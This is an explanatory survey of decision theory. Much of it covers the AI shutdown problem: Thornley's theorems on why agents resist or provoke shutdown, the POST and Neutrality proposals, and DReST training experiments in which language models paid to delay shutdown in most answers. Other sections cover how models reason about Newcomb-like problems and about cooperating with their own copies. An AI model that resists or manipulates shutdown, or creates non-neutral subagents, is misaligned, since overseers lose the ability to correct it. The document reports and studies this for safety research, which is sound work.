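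In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) shows that avoiding fanaticism altogether requires giving up even more. He points out that practical choices rarely involve a tiny chance of success. A voter's candidate might already have about a 50% chance of winning, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Efforts to prevent human extinction are similar. Nick Bostrom has estimated that a future civilization could support at least 10^52 lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 10^30 would save 10^20 lives in expectation.

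Someone who dislikes this reasoning might hold that a large enough sure improvement is always better than a small enough change in probability, whatever is at stake. For example, she might always rather save one more person for certain than prevent a 0.1 percentage point fall in the chance of saving many more people.

She starts with a plan that is certain to save a million people. She then accepts a change that saves one more person whatever happens but lowers the chance of saving the million by 0.1 percentage points. After 1,000 such changes, that chance is zero, and she is certain to save only 1,000 people. She preferred each plan to the one before, but she surely prefers the first to the last, so her preferences form a cycle.

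To avoid cycles, she must sometimes let a tiny change in probability outweigh the sure improvement, unless she denies either that saving more people is better or that a better outcome is always possible. Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid cycles, so neither can satisfy her fully. Tail discounting, for example, can ignore a one-in-a-million chance of utopia but give full weight to a one-in-a-million increase in that chance when it is already 50%. According to Tarsney, Petra Kosonen had made related observations about tail discounting, and Cibinel had argued that simply ignoring small probabilities can avoid fanaticism only by creating cycles.

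Tarsney suggests that people who find fanaticism implausible should allow incomplete preferences. The woman could regard some of the devil's swaps as neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as keeping her ticket. She would still be timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because at some point no increase in the number of years would make a swap better. But she wouldn't have to say that a 0.1% loss of probability outweighs any number of extra years.

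## Incomplete preferences and agents that accept being shut down

An agent with incomplete preferences violates completeness, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For some pairs of options, she neither ranks one above the other nor counts them as equally good.

Incomplete preferences are easy to confuse with indifference, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) uses an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which someone prefers neither a career in law nor one in philosophy. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 a year for lawyers would make her prefer law, so if she still prefers neither, she wasn't indifferent.

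She may have a ranking that she hasn't worked out yet. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, doubts that this is always the explanation, since some people seem to prefer neither option however long they think about it. But if such preferences are rational, familiar principles conflict even in simple gambles.

### A dollar in one of the boxes

The best-known conflict is a puzzle called opaque sweetening, from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). Suppose an agent has no preference between a photograph album and a painting, and still has none if $1 is added to either. Someone tossed a fair coin to decide which item went in the left box and which in the right, then added $1 to the right box. The agent may take one box without looking inside.

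| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | album | painting |
| Right box | painting + $1 | album + $1 |

Each box gives her an even chance of either prize, but the right box always contains an extra dollar, so it offers better overall prospects. This is true however we complete her preferences. If the album has utility a, the painting p and the dollar d, the left box has an expected utility of (a + p)/2 and the right box (a + p)/2 + d.

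But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between the album and the painting plus $1, and she has no preference between those. If it landed tails, she has no preference either. So she knows that if she could see inside the boxes, she would no longer prefer the right-hand box.

A third box shows that four plausible principles are inconsistent here. It contains the album and $1 if the coin landed heads, and the painting and $1 if it landed tails. The principles are:

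- If one option has a better outcome than another in every state, the agent prefers it.
- Options that give the same chances of the same prizes are equally good.
- Preferences are transitive.
- If the agent has no preference between the outcomes of two options in any state, she has no preference between the options.

The third box is better than the left box in both states, and it gives the same chances of the same prizes as the right box. By the first three principles, she must prefer the right box to the left, which contradicts the last principle.

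As his title suggests, Hare favours taking the dollar. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) likewise argues that we should compare lotteries by their overall chances even when some outcomes are unranked. The opposing view appeals to what the agent would think if she knew everything. But a friend who shared her preferences and could see into these boxes would never recommend either one, unlike the friend who can see into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. She can therefore take the dollar without going against her friend's advice. Whether she would be wrong to take the left box remains in dispute. *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves another impossibility result for agents who are ambivalent in this way.

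### Marbles and matchsticks

Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a conflict that remains even if we take the dollar. The conflict involves Negative Dominance, the principle that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Preferring the sweetened box is consistent with this principle, because the album with $1 is better than the album alone.

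Lederman's example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick, and she is neutral about risk. But she has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In the Hard Game, a fair coin toss determines which of these trades she makes.

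By Negative Dominance, she doesn't prefer the Hard Game to what she has, because she doesn't prefer either of its results to what she has. Yet on average the game gives her one extra marble and one extra matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. Lederman thinks the average leaves out the important fact that she gains marbles only when she loses matchsticks. If the average gain were the only argument for playing, he would reject it.

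However, independence leads to the same conclusion. Consider two games with a fair four-sided die:

| Roll | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −4 marbles |

The original game is an even chance of a fair bet on matchsticks or a fair bet on marbles. Mira thinks each bet is exactly as good as not playing, so by independence the whole game is too. The improved game is better than the original, so she prefers it to not playing.

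In the improved game, rolls 1 and 4 both give her four matchsticks, and on average she loses two marbles. Rolls 2 and 3 both give her four marbles, and on average she loses two matchsticks. Since she is neutral about risk to marbles alone or to matchsticks alone, the improved game is exactly as good as the Hard Game. She must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

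Lederman develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. The theory avoids giving Mira a preference that nothing in her attitude to the prizes would explain, but anyone who accepts it has to answer the arguments for independence based on sequences of choices. Lederman also considers whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete, since the conflict can't arise if they are.

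### Why an agent might interfere with its off switch

Even if incomplete preferences are irrational in people, they might be useful in machines. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) recommends more work on "constructive decision theory", which studies how we want artificial agents to behave and how to build agents that behave that way. His main example is designing a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

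Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, in which case there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. It can also interfere, lowering the chance to 10% or raising it to 90%. Its action affects nothing else. Thornley's First Theorem assumes that:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It predicts what it would do after each action and evaluates the action accordingly.
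- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
- Shifting probability between two equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference to it.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results.

If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button, it reliably tries to stop people from pressing it, because it prefers a 90% chance of the better outcome to a 50% chance. If it prefers to shut down, it reliably tries to get someone to press the button.

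The agent might leave the button alone if it had no preference about shutdown. The Second Theorem shows why this is unlikely if its preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent between them, so anything better than X is also better than Y, and anything worse than X is also worse than Y.

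Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. It runs for either a short or a long time and discovers between zero and five facts, and for a given running time it prefers more facts to fewer. A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. The agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about how long it runs.

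Interfering with the shutdown button may take time and resources that the agent could spend on its goals. The Third Theorem shows that an agent that is sometimes willing to accept less now for more later will still interfere in some cases. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of which other options are available, and that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it shuts down.

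Suppose the fact-finding agent prefers discovering five facts today and eight tomorrow to discovering six today and five tomorrow. Suppose it also prefers discovering six today and five tomorrow to discovering six today and then shutting down. By transitivity, it prefers five today and eight tomorrow to six today and shutdown, so it will give up a fact today if this keeps it running tomorrow. An agent that prefers shutdown will similarly make sacrifices to get someone to press the shutdown button. A more patient agent will give up more, but patience also helps make it useful.

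We could try to train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts we could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because "button manipulation" is a complicated concept and we can't reliably predict how AI systems will behave.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these results don't show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. In the First Theorem, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A request would be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that respected human preferences would care whether it had ignored one. Thorstad thinks an agent could fail to do everything we want and still heed an urgent warning. This objection reasonably limits what the theorems prove, but it assumes that the agent has learned some concern for people, and a shutdown button matters most if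 training has failed to produce that concern.

### Removing preferences about running time

Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to have many preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down.

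The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four when the runs are equally long. But it would have no preference between a short run with four facts and a long run with five, or even 500. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, so the Second and Third Theorems don't apply to it.

Outside simple environments, an agent can usually affect only the chances of running for different lengths of time. Suppose an AI system is writing a case brief that will receive a score from 0 to 10, and it can spend some effort on delaying its shutdown:

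| | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.10 |
| Pay to delay it | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.50 |

In this example, an agent that maximizes its expected score will interfere with shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST and Negative Dominance doesn't prefer to interfere, because it doesn't prefer either result of interfering to either result of leaving shutdown alone. But an agent with no preference might still choose at random and interfere half the time.

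Thornley therefore needs a stronger condition, Neutrality, under which the agent never accepts a lower score merely to shift probability between different lengths. In the example, paying lowers the score whenever shutdown happens, so a neutral agent reliably declines. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that POST and some further conditions imply a version of Neutrality in which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

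### Training agents to choose at random

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents with a reward called DReST, which becomes smaller when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent faces the same task repeatedly without being able to tell the rounds apart. In round i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (its score ÷ the best possible score for that length),

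where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how often it has already chosen that length, and k is how many lengths are available. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen a short run three times and a long run once. In the fifth round, DReST multiplies the reward for a short run by 0.9 and the reward for a long run by about 1.11. Since the agent can't tell which round it is in, it does best by choosing each length half the time and then scoring as highly as it can.

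Earlier experiments by Thornley and others used only very simple agents. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They measured how randomly the agents chose between earlier and later shutdown times, from 0 for always choosing the same time to 1 for an even split between two. On new grids, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while DReST agents scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. An agent that chose the same shutdown time in about 79% of runs would score 0.75.

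The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coin value available for the lengths they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

The researchers also trained language models on 2,048 prompts, most of which offered a better and a worse piece of work at each of two shutdown times. In October 2026, an update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that the order of the options had partly caused some earlier language-model results. The researchers repeated the experiments with larger models, this time randomizing the order and having the models reason briefly before answering.

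The new tests used 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task to measure random choice, and another 500 like the case brief to measure how often models paid to delay shutdown. In 300 further prompts, paying raised the expected score by no more than 0.6 points. The table compares models trained with an ordinary reward and with DReST, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Random choice: ordinary → DReST | Paid to delay | Paid for a small gain |
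|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

All the models still chose the better piece of work almost every time. Training on choices between guaranteed outcomes also affected choices between gambles, as Thornley's theory predicts. But in the main test, every DReST model still gave something up to delay shutdown in at least about two-thirds of its answers, which a neutral agent would never do.

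Two results suggest that DReST did more than make the models' answers noisier. Noise alone would push the rates towards 50%, but two of the models had rates below 50% in the small-gain test. The DReST models also still changed their shutdown time in at least 94% of answers when this improved the work at one shutdown time without making it worse at the other. Raising the randomness of an untrained model's output had little effect, but no setting made it choose between lengths as randomly as DReST did, so that comparison is inconclusive. All the tests asked models to choose between described options, so they didn't show whether a model would leave a real off switch alone.

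### Trades that leave the agent worse off

Incomplete preferences seem to expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose the agent expects a short run with five facts. It swaps this for a long run with three, and then swaps that for a short run with four. It had no preference against either swap, but it ends up with one fact fewer than it started with. It could avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. Its choice would then depend on an option that is no longer available, like that of the resolute agent with Allais's preferences.

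An agent can also end up worse off by refusing to trade. *Why Not Subagents?* models incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza, which it can swap for an anchovy pizza, and can then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. A member vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps the mushroom pizza when it could have had pepperoni.

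In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, a defender of incomplete preferences replies that an agent which looks ahead will make the first swap, and that whether it then stops at anchovy or continues to pepperoni, it doesn't end up with something worse than it could have had. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems to support the claim that such agents need not choose dominated strategies. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley reaches a similar conclusion from a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari.

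A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worries that an agent that plans ahead might settle on a plan that ensures the shutdown button is pressed, or one that ensures it isn't, and then stop its operators from changing this. Its behaviour would then be no safer than if its preferences were complete. Neutrality partly answers this worry, because blocking the operators would usually require the agent to give something up. But it doesn't rule out interference that requires no sacrifice, or that improves the agent's work no matter when shutdown happens.

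The same gap in Neutrality would let an agent create other agents that aren't neutral, if this helped it at every possible shutdown time. Asked about this, one of the researchers behind *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replied that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the original wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

The gaps in an agent's preferences might also disappear in situations unlike its training, and teaching POST reliably could be as hard as teaching an agent to want what we want. Thornley hypothesizes that POST is easier to teach, because it is a fairly simple condition and trainers can observe exactly how long an agent runs. The researchers plan to test this by comparing POST with other conditions.

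### Whether a neutral agent is useful

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose a run in a grid lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and lets the agent reach extra coins. A DReST agent presses the button only about half the time, however many extra coins there are. This isn't a failure by the measure used in the experiments, which compares the agent's score only with the best score for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected total score would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness.

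Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he is jailed. Like the student who thought studying was pointless, the tax dodger treats something his choice affects as if it were already fixed. A neutral agent is designed to evaluate its work the same way, because caring about its effect on its running time would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

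Thornley replies that neutral agents can still be useful. In most real tasks, the agent can't choose exactly when it will shut down, and for each possible shutdown time, it still prefers to have done better work. It loses only the motive to give something up for more time. Thorstad is right that this is a loss when the extra time would be worth the sacrifice, but the people in charge can still decide to keep the agent running. The researchers haven't yet measured how much total performance neutral agents lose.

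## What learning agents and language models do in these problems

Newcomb-like problems matter to people who build AI systems, because software is easier to copy and predict than people are. Companies run many copies of the same language model, and two copies that read the same instructions will tend to make the same choice, although neither causes the other's choice. Anyone with access to a model can also run it thousands of times to see how it usually behaves. Even if designers don't choose a decision theory, training will still give the system some pattern of choices in these situations.

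Even rough predictions of an agent's behaviour can matter. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving will probably do better, because the harm it prevents outweighs the time it loses. But if thousands of these cars always drive carefully, people will learn that they can cut them off, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than it was when the cars chose at random. The results depend on the car's policy as well as on what it does that day.

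### What a reward learner can settle on

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. Such a learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries the others. Its policy is its probability of taking each action.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the agent takes one box but not what it will do this time. The clear box always holds 5. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, so

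value of one box = 10p

value of both boxes = 10p + 5

average reward = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Always taking one box is the best policy, and it earns 10. But whatever p is, the agent gets 5 more on average when it takes both. As it learns this, it takes both boxes more often, the predictor fills the opaque box less often, and the average reward falls towards 5. Nobody programmed the agent to follow CDT, but it learns to take both boxes, as CDT recommends, because it compares single actions while its policy, and therefore the prediction, stays roughly the same.

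Bell and colleagues prove that an agent's final policy must be ratifiable if the policy settles down, the agent's estimates become accurate for that policy, and the agent becomes ever more likely to take the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if, given that policy, no action is better than those the agent still takes. If there were a better action, the agent would eventually notice and change its policy, provided it kept trying every action. An agent that stops experimenting early could take one box forever, because it would never find out that taking both pays more.

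Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, but a random policy can be if Death foresees only the probabilities. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting as long as small changes in the policy never make the rewards or the later situations jump. They illustrate this with a version of the story in which surviving is worth 10, dying in Aleppo 5 and dying in Damascus 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, Death does too, so

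value of Aleppo = 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

value of Damascus = 10p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p.

Both cities are worth about 6.67 when p = 2/3. This policy is the only ratifiable one and also the best, since always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always going to Damascus earns nothing.

Whether a learner reaches the two-to-one mixture depends on how it turns estimates into choices. If it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, it strongly favours one city at any given time, so it can't settle on the mixture. A "softmax" learner gives every action some probability, with more for those with higher estimates, and favours higher estimates more strongly over time. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found the mixture if this change was slow enough.

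Softmax learners also fail in the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and only one ratifiable policy, taking each action a third of the time. When a learner gets close to this policy, further learning pushes it away, and Bell and colleagues prove that its policy almost surely never settles. They suspect the same happens in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In their simulations, learners that nearly always took the action with the highest estimated value kept switching between the three moves and stayed with each for longer and longer.

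Even when a learner reaches a ratifiable policy, that policy can be poor. Suppose an agent and an opponent with the same policy each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because the agent would get nothing if only it switched to *a*, but the agent gets half as much as it would by always choosing *a*.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

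Bell and colleagues mention that a learner could avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that compares policies, based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose model of the world may not include the truth. The agent averages over the possibilities when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities, and otherwise values each policy by its worst case. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested a similar rule to protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer.

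The researchers tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The predictor responds to how often the agent takes only the opaque box. With amounts in this ratio, taking one box pays more on average once the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and in simulations the agent switched from taking two boxes to taking one at that accuracy.

The researchers had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown possibilities to guard against. It therefore succeeded by comparing policies rather than by being cautious. EDT also switches at 0.55, so this test can't distinguish the two approaches, though Aryal and colleagues think EDT chooses correctly here for the wrong reason. They report that their agent also finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus, including those that choose at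 random.

Another test shows what the caution does. One of two levers pays 1 with a probability of 0.7, the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has some chance of costing 1,000. The cautious agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent has to start with one. The table shows the results for agents that always choose what currently looks best, where the shortfall is the reward lost compared with the best policy for that world:

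| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Cautious | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Cautious | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The cautious agent does much better than a Bayesian agent whose initial beliefs are badly wrong. If the Bayesian agent's initial beliefs are right, the cautious agent does no better in a dangerous world and considerably worse in a safe one. The paper's title is therefore true only of the worst case. So far the cautious agent works only on one-step problems with few possible outcomes.

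### What language models know about decision theory

Language models are trained on the philosophical literature, so researchers can ask them about these problems as well as observe what they choose. DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions for this purpose, mostly written by Caspar Oesterheld. According to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), 407 of the questions measure how well a model reasons about situations involving copies of itself or accurate predictions of its behaviour. The other 130 measure its attitudes, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

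Only the 407 capability questions have right answers. For example, causalists and evidentialists can agree on what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, because that follows from the payoffs and the definition of CDT. They disagree about whether to follow CDT, so questions about attitudes have no neutral answer key. The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the results, leaves the attitude questions out of its scores.

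Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so the strongest models have little room to improve on these questions. A high score shows that a model can work out what a theory implies, but the model may still not act on the theory.

More capable models tend to favour EDT over CDT in their attitudes. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, attribute this finding to earlier work by Oesterheld and others, and note that Anthropic found the same trend when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison includes only these two theories, so a model that prefers FDT will usually appear to favour EDT.

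An informal test in early 2026 produced answers that fit FDT well. Seven models, one each from the Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Claude families, all said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion case, six said they would smoke and Qwen declined to answer. An evidentialist could give the same answers by using the tickle defence only in the smoking case.

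Before asking about the lesion, the tester replaced the million in Newcomb's problem with $1,001, and DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. With that prize and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so EDT and FDT recommend both boxes, as CDT always does. Grok calculated roughly the same figures but still took one box. Its answer fits none of the three theories, which suggests that a model can favour one-boxing without applying the reasoning that supports it. But the tester put each question to a model only once or a few times, and the models' stated confidence varied with the wording.

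### Training a model against its own copies

If value-based learners drift towards CDT, training might change a language model's beliefs about decision theory as well as its behaviour. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model plays against a copy of itself that reads the same prompt. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The researchers described the game in everyday terms. In one prompt, the model and another instance of it play two stallholders at a fair, who must each decide whether to hold their price or slash it.

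CDT recommends defecting, which is worth 1 point more whatever the copy does. EDT's advice depends on how closely the choices match. Copies can differ because a language model's output is partly random. If the copy makes the same choice with probability m, whichever choice that is, then

EDT(cooperate) = m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−1) = 2m − 1

EDT(defect) = m × 0 + (1 − m) × 2 = 2 − 2m.

Cooperating is better only if m is above 0.75. If the model already knew its exact probability of cooperating, its choice would give it no further evidence about the copy, and EDT would recommend defecting too, for the same reason as in the tickle defence.

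For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers at a time. They graded each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. Training then made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it.

Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so its grade is

(7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) ÷ 15 = −0.07.

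Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so its grade is

(8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.07.

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. The same happens with any other mixture:

| Answers that cooperate | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 16 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 of 16 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 16 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

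A defector always scores 1.13 more than a cooperator in the same group, although the average score falls as defection spreads. When everyone in a group cooperates, each earns 1 point, but no answer scores above the group's average, so the training doesn't reinforce cooperation there either.

In the online discussion of the experiment, one commenter argued that if a model's average reward falls during training, the method has failed badly. The reply was that standard reinforcement learning improves a model's results against a fixed opponent, and the trained Kimi would score higher than the original against any given opponent. Its average reward falls only because the copies it plays against have changed too. Developers who want copies to cooperate could reward each one for the whole team's points, which would give mutual cooperation the highest reward.

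After 70 rounds of training, Kimi had learned to defect, and some of the views it stated had changed as well. When the researchers asked it for the correct decision theory, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before, based on 1,000 samples. It had mostly favoured FDT and similar theories when it didn't name CDT. (Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training, each chose FDT in 100 answers out of 100.)

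On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Of the 24, 21 concerned specific situations: 8 involved several parties, 7 a predictor, 3 a prisoner's dilemma against copies and 3 a stag hunt, a game in which players do best by coordinating. The other 3 were abstract, as were both answers that moved towards EDT. On this benchmark, then, Kimi's advice about specific cases clearly changed, but its answers to abstract questions hardly changed on net. The best evidence that its general view changed is its answer when asked directly which theory is correct.

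Even that view depended on how the researchers asked. Kimi never called cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational before training, but did so 18 out of 20 times afterwards. Yet when asked whether LessWrong, where many users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, it answered no 20 out of 20 times both before and after training.

The researchers say they have shown only that such an effect is possible. They chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to detect, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. The push towards CDT could be much weaker in more varied training with several agents, though there might also be far more of that training. Developers might also be able to reverse the effect with further training.

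### Telling models how similar they are

Two AI agents that meet in practice often won't be exact copies. They may run on different models, or on the same model with different instructions. Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when the prompt includes a similarity score for the players, from 0% to 100%. They sampled ten choices at each score.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the score rose. They always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

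- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, even when the prompt said the players were 100% similar.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less often at higher scores, and never at 100%.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random and became only slightly more cooperative as the score rose.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the switch. Most of them aimed to maximize their own points, and few mentioned the good of both players. Many treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice as them, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment and a score of b, cooperating is then worth 2b − 1 and defecting 0, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. A few models assumed instead that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, which raises the threshold to 75%. GPT 5.4 mini tended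 to reason like a causalist, treating the other player as a separate agent whose choice it couldn't affect.

For an evidentialist, a similarity score matters only if it is evidence about what the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested whether five language models took this into account by telling them where the score came from. In some prompts it came from comparing moral judgements or answers to decision problems, and in others from random coin tosses or die rolls. Matching coin tosses give neither EDT nor FDT a reason to cooperate. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that the random scores were meaningless, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 treated random scores much like the others.

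Another problem was that realistic similarity scores depended on which questions the models answered. Scores based on how often two models gave the same answers were low for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the models nearly always defected. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions were higher, and the models mostly cooperated. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning and rated their similarity themselves, the ratings were high on every test, including the exam. A developer could therefore make the same two models cooperate or defect by choosing a different questionnaire, without learning anything about how either would treat the other.

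### Whether stated views predict behaviour

The Kimi experiment shows that training a model to defect can change the theory it endorses. It doesn't show that the endorsement causes the behaviour, or that a model which endorses FDT will cooperate with its copies when it could gain by defecting. One commenter on the experiment suspects that models just tell users what those users probably want to hear. Someone who asks about FDT is probably a fan of it, so a model could name FDT without any general tendency to follow it.

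The choices in the similarity study are better evidence about behaviour than answers about theories, but the models were responding to a described game with points that made no difference to them. As with the shutdown tests, we don't know how they would act in a real task. The games also covered only a small part of decision theory. Cooperating with a similar player fits both EDT and FDT. The two theories prescribe different choices in cases such as XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker, but DTBench doesn't yet score models on that difference.

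If standard training pushes agents towards CDT, it is surprising that the stated views of more capable models lean away from it. One of DTBench's developers thinks this is because AI companies don't yet do much of the kind of multi-agent training that would push models towards CDT. Another possibility is that models' stated views come mainly from the text they were trained on, while their behaviour depends more on what training has rewarded. A commenter on the Kimi experiment therefore asked for a benchmark of what models choose when they face such decisions, to complement the existing benchmark of what they say.

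## Acting when unsure which decision theory is right

Someone who knows the arguments for CDT, EDT and their rivals may still be unsure which theory is right, and may have to choose before settling the question. She could treat this like any other uncertainty and give each theory some weight. Some philosophers instead think that there is more than one standard of rational choice, or that some decisions have no rational option.

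### Weighing theories by credence and stakes

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that a decision-maker should take her uncertainty about decision theories into account. An earlier version of the argument, in *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014), values an option by averaging the values it has under each theory, weighted by the agent's credence in that theory:

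MEV(A) = sum over all theories D of Cr(D) × (value of A under D).

MEV stands for meta expected value. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 under EDT and two-boxing $11,000. One-boxing therefore gains $979,000 under EDT, while it loses $1,000 under CDT. If c is her credence in EDT and the rest of her credence is in CDT, she should take one box when

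c × 979,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000,

which means when c is above about 0.1%. Someone who is 99.8% sure that CDT is right should therefore still take one box.

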